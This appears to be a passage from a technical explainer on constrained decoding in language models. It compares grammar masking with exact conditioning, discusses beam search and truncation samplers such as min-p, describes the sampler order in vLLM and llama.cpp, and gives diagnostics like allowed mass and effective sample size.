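$$Q(y) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t} = \frac{P(y)}{W(y)}, \qquad W(y) = \prod_t Z_t$$

where $Q(y)$ is the probability of $y$ under masked sampling and $W(y)$ is its path weight. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, derive this identity and several of its consequences. The formula resembles $P(y)/Z$, except that $Z$ is one number for all outputs, while $W(y)$ depends on the path. *AdapTrack* (2025) puts this in terms of odds: when one compares two valid outputs under masking, the sums from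 the separate steps do not cancel.

| Output | Unconstrained $P(y)$ | Path weight $W(y)$ | Masked $Q(y)$ | Exact $P(y \mid L)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No objection" | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.045 |
| "Yes, with changes" | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.955 |
| `00000` | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| any one string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

No allowed mass exceeds 1, so no path weight does either, and $Q(y)$ is at least $P(y)$. Masking therefore never makes a valid output less likely than it is in one unconstrained draw. But whenever $W(y)$ is greater than $Z$, the output is less likely under masking than it would be if we repeated unconstrained draws until one was valid. The mask raises the probability of "Yes, with changes" from 0.15 to 0.30, while repeated drawing would raise it to 0.955. The mask doesn't change the probabilities of the sixteen strings that start with 1, which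 repeated drawing would nearly double.

Masking raises the probability of outputs with the smallest path weight by the largest factor, because those are the outputs where the mask removed the most probability along the way. "No objection" becomes 100 times as probable as before because the model gave its second token a very low probability.

Averaged over masked samples, the path weight equals the valid fraction:

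$$\sum_{y \in L} Q(y)\,W(y) = \sum_{y \in L} P(y) = Z$$

In the example, $Z$ = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157. So if the path weights are not all equal, some lie above $Z$ and some below, and masking makes some outputs too rare and others too common. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that getting the weights takes almost no extra computation, because the software already computes each allowed mass when it rescales the probabilities.

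Small differences in allowed mass compound over long outputs. If the allowed mass is 0.99 at each of 200 tokens, the path weight is about 0.13, but if it is 0.98, the path weight is about 0.018. Masking removes only 1% or 2% of the probability at each step, yet it shifts the odds between two such outputs by a factor of more than seven.

### When masking and exact conditioning agree

Alpay and Senturk prove that the masked and exact probabilities at a single step are equal only if future validity is the same after every allowed token. They also show that the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest future validity. For the first word of the approval example, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so the bound is 3.9, while the actual divergence is about 1.6. For complete outputs, the two distributions agree only if every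 valid output has the same path weight.

Masking doesn't change the odds between outputs if the constraint forces a fixed sequence of tokens at the start and then allows any token. The forced tokens reduce the path weight of every output by the same factor.

Masking and exact conditioning can differ even when the answer is a single label, such as "Yes" or "No", because the end token is also a choice. Suppose the model would stop after "No" 90% of the time but after "Yes" only 20% of the time, because it tends to add an explanation. Exact conditioning then makes the odds of "No" against "Yes" 4.5 times what they are under masking. This seems the wrong result if the aim is to learn how likely the model is to answer yes or no, since an answer that begins "Yes, because" is also a yes. Exact conditioning preserves the model's odds among texts of the permitted form, which may differ from its odds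 of answering yes or no in any form.

The two methods must also give similar probabilities if the model nearly always follows the format unaided. Both start from the unconstrained probabilities of the valid outputs and add the missing $1 - Z$, but they divide it among those outputs differently. The probabilities they give any group of outputs can therefore differ by at most $1 - Z$. If the model produces valid output 93% of the time for a prompt, the difference is at most seven percentage points. The bound is no help when $Z$ is small, which is often the case for long or unusual formats.

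### Why the software cannot simply compute future validity

If the software could compute $F$, it could apply the exact rule at every step. But $F$ is a sum over all possible continuations, and with 1,000 legal tokens at each of the next 20 steps, there are $10^{60}$ of them, too many to enumerate.

A program can count the grammar's legal continuations without such a list. They depend only on the parser state, so the program can work backwards and count them once per state. This shortcut doesn't work for the model's probabilities. Park and colleagues explain that the grammar's part of the calculation splits up by rule, but the neural network computes the last token's probability from the entire text before it. The model can therefore continue two prefixes in the same parser state very differently. Inside the same string field, for example, it might close the quotation mark right after "Paris"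 but write another forty words after "It depends".

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that the difficulty is more than a lack of cleverness. They take a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables and construct a model that first writes $m$ random bits, one value for each variable. If these values satisfy the formula, the model ends the output at once. If not, it writes one more symbol before the end. Every single next-token probability is easy to compute. Now require the output, end token included, to be exactly $m + 1$ tokens long. The valid fraction is

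$$Z = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^m}$$

Anyone who could compute $Z$ quickly for every such model could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Computing $Z$ exactly is #P-hard, even though a fixed length is a very simple constraint that a finite automaton can check. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) gives another simple example, in which conditioning a model on its sentence ending in "dog" requires adding up the probabilities of all sentences that end that way.

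Training a new model to produce the exact distribution runs into a similar obstacle. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, some combinations of an efficient model and an efficiently checkable constraint have an exact conditional distribution that no efficient left-to-right model can match. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that requires the solution to be correct. An efficient model with the exact distribution would give a puzzle a positive probability only if it had a solution, so we could use its probabilities to tell efficiently which puzzles are solvable.

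These are worst-case results about models built to contain a hard problem. They rule out an exact method that works for every model and constraint, but they don't rule out good approximations for an ordinary language model and schema.

Some cases are easy to solve exactly. Pachet and Roy mention a fixed opening, which the software can insert before generation starts, and Markov models, whose next-token probabilities depend on a limited memory of the past. For a Markov model, a program can combine that memory with the automaton's state and work backwards. If the valid outputs form a short list, as in the approval example, the software can compute the probability of each one, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and sample from the list.

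### Greedy decoding under a mask

Greedy decoding doesn't sample, but it can go wrong in the same way. In the approval example it picks "No", because 0.7 is greater than 0.3, and then has to continue with " objection". That output has an unconstrained probability of 0.007, while the other valid output, at 0.15, is 21 times as probable.

Even without a mask, greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, because a likely first token may lead to unlikely text. A mask adds to this risk because it may remove the continuation that made the first token likely.

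Greedy decoding can miss the most probable valid output even when it accounts for the probability that each token leads to a valid output. Suppose that one first token leads to three valid outputs with probability 0.1 each, and another leads to a single valid output with probability 0.2. The exact rule weights each token by the total probability of the valid outputs it leads to, so the first token gets 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. Greedy decoding picks that token and ends with an output of probability 0.1 instead of the one with probability 0.2.

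Pachet and Roy prove that finding the most probable complete output is NP-hard in general, and remains NP-hard with simple constraints on which tokens may appear at each position. Software therefore has to search for that output and may not find it.

### What beam search fixes

Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once. At each step it extends each of them by every allowed token, then keeps the $B$ most probable results, where $B$ is the beam width. With a width of 2, it keeps both "No", with probability 0.7, and "Yes", with probability 0.3. After the next step their extensions have probabilities of 0.007 and 0.15, so it correctly selects "Yes, with changes".

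This works only if the search ranks partial outputs by the model's original probabilities. If it uses the rescaled probabilities after masking, " objection" counts as certain, "No objection" scores 0.7 against 0.3, and no beam width will help. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that rescaling can give a valid sequence a high score even when the model assigns its tokens low probabilities.

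They also compared greedy decoding and beam search under the same grammar masks, using Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters and a beam width of 3. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Model size | Greedy | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| finding names in text | 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 |
| | 3B | 0.681 | 0.819 |
| | 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 |
| translating English into sign-language glosses | 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 |
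| | 3B | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| | 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 |
| classifying scientific abstracts | 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| | 3B | 0.442 | 0.457 |
| | 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 |

Beam search did better in all nine comparisons but took about three times as much generation work. The gain was large on names, which suggests that greedy decoding often committed to tokens too early there. The gain was small on the abstracts. These models are small by current standards, and beam search would have less to correct in a more capable model that already puts most of its probability on valid text.

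Beam search still ranks partial outputs by the probability of what they already contain, so it can discard one that would have led to a better complete output. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, study this problem in grid beam search, a method for generating text that must include certain words. It groups partial outputs by how many of the required words they contain and keeps the best few in each group. Partial outputs with common required words tend to outrank those with rare ones, even though every finished output must include the rare words too. In their example, the tokens a, b, c and d, listed from most common to rarest, are all required, and the most probable complete string is "dcba". A beam of width 3 never finds this string because it discards the partial outputs that start with rare tokens.

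Keeping a separate beam for every combination of required words already used would avoid the unfair comparison, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional one. Papay and Klinger instead subtract from each score an estimate of how improbable the missing words are, based on how common each one is. In their experiments, this method found more probable strings than ordinary grid beam search. The estimate ignores context, so it can be badly wrong for a particular sentence.

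A wider beam also doesn't bring the odds closer to the exact conditional distribution, because beam search looks for the single most probable output. In the approval example, it always returns "Yes, with changes" and never "No objection", which has a 4.5% probability. A developer may want that for a database query, but it doesn't suit test data or a set of varied suggestions.

When many wordings are possible, the most probable single output can also be strange. A free-text field may have thousands of good values that share the total probability, leaving each with a tiny amount. Lipkin and colleagues note that ranking by sequence probability unfairly penalises tokens in such places, whereas the probability mass on allowed tokens stays high. Searching for the most probable output also favours short ones. For the opening "The Fed says", Lew and colleagues found that a search with a wide beam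 returned just "no". The 2023 model LLaMA-7B gave this completion a probability of roughly 1 in 125,000, but each longer sentence was even less probable. A narrower beam reduces the bias but runs more often into the dead ends of greedy decoding.

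## Combining a mask with temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Besides favouring short outputs, a search for the most probable text tends to get stuck in repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the language model GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns that speak English. Beam search with a width of 32 ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution failed differently, producing a story about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

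Holtzman and colleagues blamed incoherent sampled text on an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens, which are each improbable but together get more probability than they should. If the tail has 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one tail token, and the model conditions every later token on it. Truncation sampling removes the tail before each draw. Developers who add a grammar often already use truncation, so the software has to combine the grammar mask with the truncation mask.

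### Masks made from the model's own probabilities

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues trace it to a 2018 paper on story generation by Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, and note that the best GPT-2 samples of early 2019 relied on it. They proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, as an alternative. It keeps the smallest set of tokens $K_t$ whose total probability reaches a threshold $\pi$ (the p in top-p):

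$$\sum_{v \in K_t} p(v \mid y_{<t}) \ge \pi$$

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction $m$ of the highest one:

$$K_t = \{v : p(v \mid y_{<t}) \ge m \cdot \max_w p(w \mid y_{<t})\}$$

The same kind of threshold had appeared in 2023 as one part of contrastive decoding, a method that compares the probabilities of two models.

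Top-k and nucleus sampling each apply a mask computed from the model's own probabilities. The software then divides each kept token's probability by the total for all kept tokens, just as it divides by the allowed mass after a grammar mask. Unlike a grammar mask, a truncation mask always keeps the most probable token, so truncation alone always leaves at least one token to draw.

Nguyen and colleagues print a model's probabilities for two unfinished sentences. After "The battle that ensued", the model gives "was" 70.3%, "lasted" 9.5%, "between" 6.2% and "left" 4.5%. In a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of", it gives "light" 98.3%, "sunlight" 1.3%, and "water" and "sunshine" 0.1% each. The rules keep these tokens:

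| Rule | Battle: kept | Battle: mass | Rainbow: kept | Rainbow: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top-k, $k$ = 3 | was, lasted, between | 0.860 | light, sunlight, and water or sunshine | 0.997 |
| nucleus, $\pi$ = 0.9 | was, lasted, between, left | 0.905 | light | 0.983 |
| min-p, $m$ = 0.1 | was, lasted | 0.798 | light | 0.983 |

Top-k keeps three tokens in both sentences, although the rainbow sentence has only one or two sensible continuations. Holtzman and colleagues objected to any fixed $k$ for this reason. A small $k$ makes the text bland where many words would fit, while a large $k$ lets in bad tokens where few words would fit and then raises their probability by rescaling. In their experiments, the number of candidates under nucleus sampling varied from one to about a thousand.

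*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 as typical nucleus thresholds, and 5, 10 and 100 as typical values of $k$. For min-p, Nguyen and colleagues recommend an $m$ between 0.05 and 0.1. They advise against combining truncation rules, since developers tuned each one for use alone. In the battle sentence, top-k with $k$ = 3 followed by rescaling raises the combined probability of "was" and "lasted" to 0.93. A nucleus threshold of 0.9 then keeps only those two tokens, fewer than either rule would keep on its own.

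Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so it has no effect on which ones top-k keeps. But a higher temperature enlarges the nucleus. Under min-p, a temperature of $T$ has the same effect on the kept set as replacing the fraction $m$ with $m^T$, so at a temperature of 3, a fraction of 0.1 becomes 0.001.

In the rainbow sentence, a temperature of 3 lowers "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 then keeps so many other tokens that "light" rises only to 38.2%, while min-p leaves only "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%. Min-p has this advantage only if the software applies the temperature before truncating. If it truncates first, the nucleus contains only "light", and changing the temperature cannot add another token.

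### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. On grade-school math problems with Mistral 7B, min-p scored slightly below nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7 (35.2% against 36.1%), above it at 1.0 (30.9% against 27.7%) and far above it at 1.5 (18.4% against 0.7%). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3, compared with 0.5% for nucleus sampling. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, which offers four answers per question, so the min-p result shows only that the output was still readable enough to contain an answer.

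ICLR, a major machine learning conference, selected the min-p paper for an oral presentation in 2025. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) then re-examined its evidence and rejected its main conclusions. The original analysis of the human ratings had left out a third of the scores, all for plain temperature sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve comparisons on the ratings, and min-p was significantly better in five, or in one after a correction for the number of tests. The min-p paper had also claimed that 54,000 software repositories used the method, but its authors withdrew that figure, which came from a text search for "min-p" with many false hits.

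Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the math test with nine small models, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. With the same number of tuning attempts for each rule, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others on two of twelve models. They suggest that all the samplers perform about equally well after equal tuning, but say more research is needed to confirm this.

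The two papers partly address different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared rules at the same temperature, and min-p does seem to limit the damage when that temperature is very high. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each rule at its own best temperature, which removes most of min-p's advantage. In a second human study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p did better than the other rules mainly at settings where every rule was rated lower. For a developer who wants JSON at an ordinary temperature, the choice between nucleus and min-p probably matters less than whether truncation comes before or after the grammar mask.

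### Truncation rescales locally too

Truncation changes the odds between whole outputs for the same reason a grammar mask does. At each step, the software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, and that sum differs between steps. In an example with $k$ = 2, a model gives the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Ten continuations follow A, with probability 0.1 each, and two follow B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After A, top-k may keep any two of the ten tokens, since the definition in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) breaks ties arbitrarily.

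| Output | Model's probability | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a kept token (two such outputs) | 0.05 each | 0.25 each | 0.083 each |
| B and its likelier token | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| B and its rarer token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.083 |

The four surviving outputs have a total probability of 0.60, so a single global rescaling divides each output's probability by 0.60. This leaves an output that starts with A as probable as the rarer output that starts with B. Rescaling at each step makes the A output five times as probable as that B output, because the A output's path weight is 0.2 and the B output's is 1.

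Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, named this effect local normalisation distortion. They measured a large distortion for top-k and temperature sampling and a smaller one for nucleus sampling. *TempTest* uses the traces this distortion leaves in finished text to detect machine-written text, even when the source model is unknown.

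Gareev and colleagues prove that for some models the KL divergence between local and global rescaling grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also prove that if truncation keeps at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the probability at every step, the divergence over $T$ tokens is at most $T \log(1/p_{\min})$. A nucleus threshold of 0.9 gives a limit of about 0.1 per token. Top-k has a much higher limit. If all tokens were equally probable, $k$ = 100 would keep only 100 / 50,432 of the probability in the vocabulary they used, for a limit of about 6.2 per token.

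It would be natural to expect better text from global rescaling, since it preserves the model's odds among the surviving outputs. Gareev and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They approximated global rescaling by drawing 500 texts in the usual way for each sample and accepting or rejecting them in turn according to their path weights. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, mostly went down:

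| Setting (largest model) | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once |
|---|---|---|
| top-k, $k$ = 100 | 0.377 | 0.061 |
| nucleus, $\pi$ = 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.110 |
| nucleus, $\pi$ = 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.278 |

The globally rescaled texts were shorter and more repetitive. Gareev and colleagues point out that once a model falls into a loop, it gives the next repetition a high probability, so truncation removes very little. Looping text therefore has a high path weight. Unlike global rescaling, local rescaling favours texts with lower path weights over looping text.

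The example with A and B suggests why this happens. The model starts with A half the time, and local rescaling preserves that share. Global rescaling reduces it to 17%, only because ten equally good continuations follow A and top-k keeps two of them. Global rescaling penalises any opening that can continue in many ways, and varied writing has many such openings.

The tokens that a grammar removes after a prefix would have led to outputs that the program cannot use, whereas the eight tokens that top-k removed after A were as good as the two it kept. The Pythia results are therefore weak evidence against exact conditioning on a format. They also come from small models, an automatic score and texts written without a real prompt. They are still a reason for caution with free-text fields, where staying close to the model's probabilities over whole texts can also produce more short or repetitive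 texts.

### Mask first or truncate first

Suppose a schema allows only `true`, `false` or `null` in a field. The model gives these values probabilities of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and gives 0.50 to `yes` and 0.30 to `probably`, which the grammar forbids.

If the software applies the grammar mask first, the three legal tokens, which together had probability 0.20, are rescaled to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 then keeps all three, because the first two total only 0.85. If the software truncates first, the nucleus contains `yes`, `probably` and `true`, which total 0.92. The grammar mask then removes `yes` and `probably`, so `true` is sampled with probability 1. If the software truncates first with a threshold of 0.8, the nucleus contains only `yes` and `probably`, and the mask leaves no token to sample.

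The other rules depend on the order too. Each cell gives the final probabilities of `true`, `false` and `null`:

| Rule | Mask first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| nucleus, $\pi$ = 0.9 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 1, 0, 0 |
| nucleus, $\pi$ = 0.8 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | no token left |
| top-k, $k$ = 3 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 1, 0, 0 |
| top-k, $k$ = 2 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | no token left |
| min-p, $m$ = 0.1 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 |
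| min-p, $m$ = 0.3 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | no token left |

Applying an exact grammar mask before truncation ensures that there is a token to sample at every step. The mask always leaves at least one token, and truncation then keeps the most probable of those that remain.

If truncation comes before the mask, nucleus sampling with threshold $\pi$ can remove every allowed token only if their total probability is at most $1 - \pi$, because the tokens outside the nucleus have no more than that in total. At a threshold of 0.9, the allowed tokens must total 10% or less, which is normal at the first character of a JSON object if the prompt has no instruction to write JSON. Top-k has no such limit. If two forbidden tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and sixteen allowed ones have 0.05 each, $k = 2$ removes every allowed token although their total is 0.8.

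If the mask is applied first, truncation no longer protects against tokens from the tail. It compares the legal tokens only with each other, so in the example `null` comes up 15% of the time although the model gave it 3%. Where the allowed mass is 0.001, every legal token may be an implausible continuation, and a nucleus threshold of 0.9 will still keep most of their combined probability. Truncating first gives a better result in the row for 0.9, since `true` is presumably the legal token closest in meaning to `yes`. But it works only when the model already gives legal tokens a fairly high probability, so it can't be relied on to produce legal output.

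### What vLLM and llama.cpp do

vLLM masks first. According to AWS Neuron, the documentation for Amazon's own AI chips, standard vLLM applies the grammar mask to the logits on the GPU after the model has computed them and before the sampler starts. vLLM's documentation lists the sampler's steps in this order:

1. exclude tokens outside a developer's list of allowed tokens, then exclude banned words;
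2. enforce a minimum length and add any fixed adjustments to individual logits;
3. apply penalties for repetition;
4. divide by the temperature;
5. apply min-p;
6. apply top-k and nucleus sampling, and draw.

The version for Amazon's chips also applies the grammar mask before sampling. It has to pass the mask into the model's compiled program because sampling happens there too.

Masking first prevents truncation from emptying the set of allowed tokens, but other settings in this list still can. If a developer bans a word that is the only permitted value of a field, the grammar and the ban together exclude every token. A minimum length causes the same conflict if a JSON object is complete before that length is reached, since the grammar may then allow only the end token, which the length rule forbids.

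Repetition penalties can change the content of the output, but they don't break the format. They lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and JSON has to repeat quotation marks and commas. At the end of a word inside a string, the closing quotation mark and another word are both legal, so a penalty on the quotation mark can make the string run on. Where only one token is legal, the penalty has no effect.

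llama.cpp's *sampling.cpp*, part of a popular program for running models on personal computers, takes a different approach by default. It first draws a token with the usual temperature and truncation settings but without the grammar. It then checks that single token. If the token is legal, the software keeps it. Otherwise it restores the original logits, applies the grammar mask, runs the temperature and truncation steps again and draws a second time. A switch called `grammar_first` makes it mask from the start.

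The reason is speed. In *Grammar Resampling*, a proposal to add the same scheme to the related library LLamaSharp, martindevans (2025) explains that a grammar takes longer to apply the more tokens it has to check. When the model follows the format unaided, the scheme checks only one token per step instead of the whole vocabulary. In December 2025, ggerganov (2025) restored the scheme to llama.cpp in *common : restore grammar-based rejection sampling*.

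Without truncation, drawing first gives exactly the same probabilities as masking. A legal token $v$ can come up in the first draw, with probability $p(v)$, or in the second, after a first draw that failed with probability $1 - Z_t$:

$$p(v) + (1 - Z_t)\,\frac{p(v)}{Z_t} = \frac{p(v)}{Z_t}$$

For `true`, that is 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.60. A temperature setting doesn't affect this equality, because both draws use it.

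With truncation, the two draws no longer use the same set of tokens. At a nucleus threshold of 0.9, the first draw is from `yes`, `probably` and `true`, and the probability of drawing `true` is 0.12 / 0.92, or about 0.13. The other 87% of the time, the software applies the mask and draws again, with probabilities of 0.60 for `true`, 0.25 for `false` and 0.15 for `null`. The overall probabilities are 0.65 for `true`, 0.22 for `false` and 0.13 for `null`. These values lie between the results of the two fixed orders, fairly close to those from masking first.

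When the model puts most of its probability on legal tokens, the first draw usually succeeds, and the software has in effect truncated first. When most of the probability is on illegal tokens, nearly every token comes from the second draw, which masks first. The scheme therefore excludes low-probability tokens when the first draw succeeds and still finds a legal token when it fails. At a threshold of 0.8, the first draw in the example always fails, and the second returns `true` 71% of the time and `false` 29%. If the second draw selects nothing, the program stops with an error and an instruction to check the sampling configuration.

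Two servers with the same model, grammar and nucleus threshold can produce different values in the same field if one applies the mask before truncation and the other applies it after. A comparison between them should either turn truncation off or use the same order on both.

### Temperature and the allowed mass

Temperature and a grammar mask work in either order. The mask removes tokens, the temperature raises the ratio between any two remaining probabilities to the power $1/T$, and neither operation affects the other. But temperature does change how much probability the mask removes:

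| Temperature | Allowed mass | `true`, `false`, `null` after masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the allowed mass falls towards zero if the grammar forbids the most probable token, as it does here, and rises towards 1 if the grammar allows it. A very high temperature makes all tokens almost equally likely, so the allowed mass approaches the fraction of the vocabulary that the grammar allows. That fraction is three in five for this toy vocabulary, but three in 128,000 for a real one.

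With a large vocabulary, raising the temperature can quickly shift probability from legal tokens to illegal ones. Suppose a colon is the only legal token and has a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens. At a temperature of 2, the colon's probability drops to about 0.03, so rejection sampling would fail at this step about 97% of the time. Masked sampling always picks the colon, so it can return valid JSON even at a temperature where the text inside the strings is nonsense. Truncation still helps inside those strings, because the grammar allows most of the vocabulary there, including most of the unlikely tokens.

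Developers often set a low temperature for structured output, which reduces the variation between runs but doesn't bring the odds closer to exact conditioning. In the approval example from the previous section, masked sampling at a temperature of 1 returned "No objection" 70% of the time, against 4.5% under exact conditioning. That share rises to 84% (0.49 / 0.58) at a temperature of 0.5 and to 100% at zero. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because "No" stays more likely than "Yes" at every temperature, so the share of "No objection" never falls below half.

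*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) offers a useful way to see why. It treats greedy choice and temperature sampling as exact solutions of an optimisation problem that balances a high expected score against a second term, which for temperature sampling rewards spreading the probability out. In symbols, the software picks the next-token distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\ell_t(v) + T\,H(q)$$

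where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $q$ is. A grammar mask adds the condition that $q$ is zero for forbidden tokens. The temperature only sets the balance between the two terms, and both concern the next token alone. How likely the model is to finish a legal output after that token doesn't enter the calculation at any value of $T$.

Temperature can make equally probable outputs unequal even when nothing is forbidden. In the model with A and B, without top-k, a temperature of 0.5 leaves A and B equally probable, and likewise the ten continuations of A, so each output that starts with A keeps its probability of 0.05. After B, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, so the rarer output falls from 0.05 to 0.006, about an eighth of the probability of each output that starts with A.

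A global version of temperature would raise the probability of each complete output to the power $1/T$ and rescale once. At a temperature of 0.5, that means squaring 0.007 and 0.15 in the approval example, which gives "Yes, with changes" a probability of 99.8% after rescaling. This is easy with two permitted answers, but a schema with free text requires the same computationally demanding sum over all valid outputs as exact conditioning.

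## Checking how far a constraint is pushing the model

The approval example was easy to analyse because it had two valid outputs with known probabilities. A developer with a real schema doesn't have a list of every valid output and its probability. But software that applies a full mask already computes the allowed mass at every step, and most of the useful checks need little else.

### Logging the allowed mass

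At each step, the software should save the allowed mass $Z_t$, the number of allowed tokens, the chosen token and the most probable forbidden token. Truncation and repetition penalties are best switched off for the test, since they change the distribution in ways the allowed mass doesn't capture. *The Parser Already Knows* used a temperature of 1 and no truncation for this reason. A developer who needs another temperature can compute $Z_t$ after applying it, and the results then describe the model at that temperature.

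The logarithm is convenient because its values can be summed over an output. Reddy and colleagues show that $-\log Z_t$ equals the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the mask. An allowed mass of 0.5 gives 0.69, and one of 0.01 gives 4.6. They call the total over an output the "projection tax". Its average over masked outputs is the KL divergence between masked sampling and the unconstrained model. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) adds the condition that both must use the same stopping rule, including any token limit.

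Lipkin and colleagues treat a very low allowed mass as a sign of a dead end, a point where only a few improbable tokens can continue the text. The token that caused the dead end usually comes earlier. In the approval example, the allowed mass is 1 at "No" and 0.01 at " objection", so the developer has to work back from the drop to the last step where the model could plausibly have produced a different token. Grouping the allowed-mass values by schema field makes it easier to compare many outputs, because the same field can start at a different token number in each one.

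The most probable forbidden token often explains the drop. Parys and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the body of a small program, and at the first step the grammar allowed only one of 128,256 tokens. The model put 27.7% of its probability on `(set` and 8.0% on `(check`. Both begin real commands in the language, but neither can start a solution. At later steps the model typically put 2% to 8% on forbidden tokens.

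Software that checks single draws instead of the whole vocabulary, as llama.cpp does by default, often doesn't compute $Z_t$, but Lipkin and colleagues show how to estimate it from such draws. The software draws from the unmasked distribution until it has $L + 1$ legal tokens, with $L$ at least 1, and counts the illegal ones, $n$. Then $L/(n + L)$ is an unbiased estimate of $Z_t$. With two legal draws and three illegal ones, $L = 1$ and the estimate is 1/4.

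### Estimating the valid fraction

Multiplying the allowed masses along an output gives its path weight $W$, whose average over masked samples equals the valid fraction $Z$, as an earlier section derived. The average over a finite number of masked outputs is therefore an unbiased estimate of $Z$, provided the mask never leads to a dead end. If some runs do hit a dead end or the token limit, they have to count as zero. Leaving them out makes the estimate too high. (With a token limit, $Z$ means the probability that an unconstrained output is valid and finishes within the limit.)

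In the five-bit example, half of the masked outputs are `00000`, with a path weight of 1/16, and the other half have a path weight of 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{17}{32} \approx 0.53$$

Another way to estimate $Z$ is to draw unconstrained outputs and count the valid ones, but for the same number of samples this is never more precise than using path weights. Path weights lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most $Z(1-Z)$, the variance of a yes-or-no count. Counting is especially imprecise when valid outputs are rare. In one problem from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs from Llama 3.1 8B were valid. This suggests a valid fraction of 0.4%, but is consistent with a true value anywhere between about 0.05% and 1.4%.

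The valid fraction can be low even when the mask hasn't changed the odds between valid outputs. For example, if each five-bit string must follow an opening brace, and the model gives that brace a probability of 0.001, $Z$ falls to 0.00053 but the odds don't change.

### Effective sample size

What distorts the odds is the inequality of the path weights, which the effective sample size summarises:

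$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If 100 masked samples of the five-bit grammar contain `00000` fifty times, the weights add up to 53.1 and their squares to 50.2, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 56. After a correction with the weights, which the next section covers, those 100 samples give estimates roughly as precise as 56 draws from the exact conditional distribution would. For the approval example, with 70 answers of "No objection" and 30 of "Yes, with changes", $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 33.

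A high effective sample size can be misleading because the formula only includes outputs that the sampler has found. For example, a model might start with token A 0.1% of the time and then always finish validly. The other 99.9% of the time, it starts with token B, after which the mask forces an output with a path weight of one in a million. There is a 90% chance that 100 masked samples would all start with B. They would then have equal weights and an effective sample size of 100, although exact conditioning would start with A 99.9% of the time. Only more samples, or testing a known good answer, would reveal the problem.

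If a test question has a known correct answer, a developer can compare that answer's path weight $W$, which Nguyen and colleagues use to analyse masking, with the estimate of $Z$. Masking returns the answer $Z/W$ times as often as exact conditioning would. For "Yes, with changes", this ratio is 0.157 / 0.5, or about 0.31.

### Measuring the KL divergence

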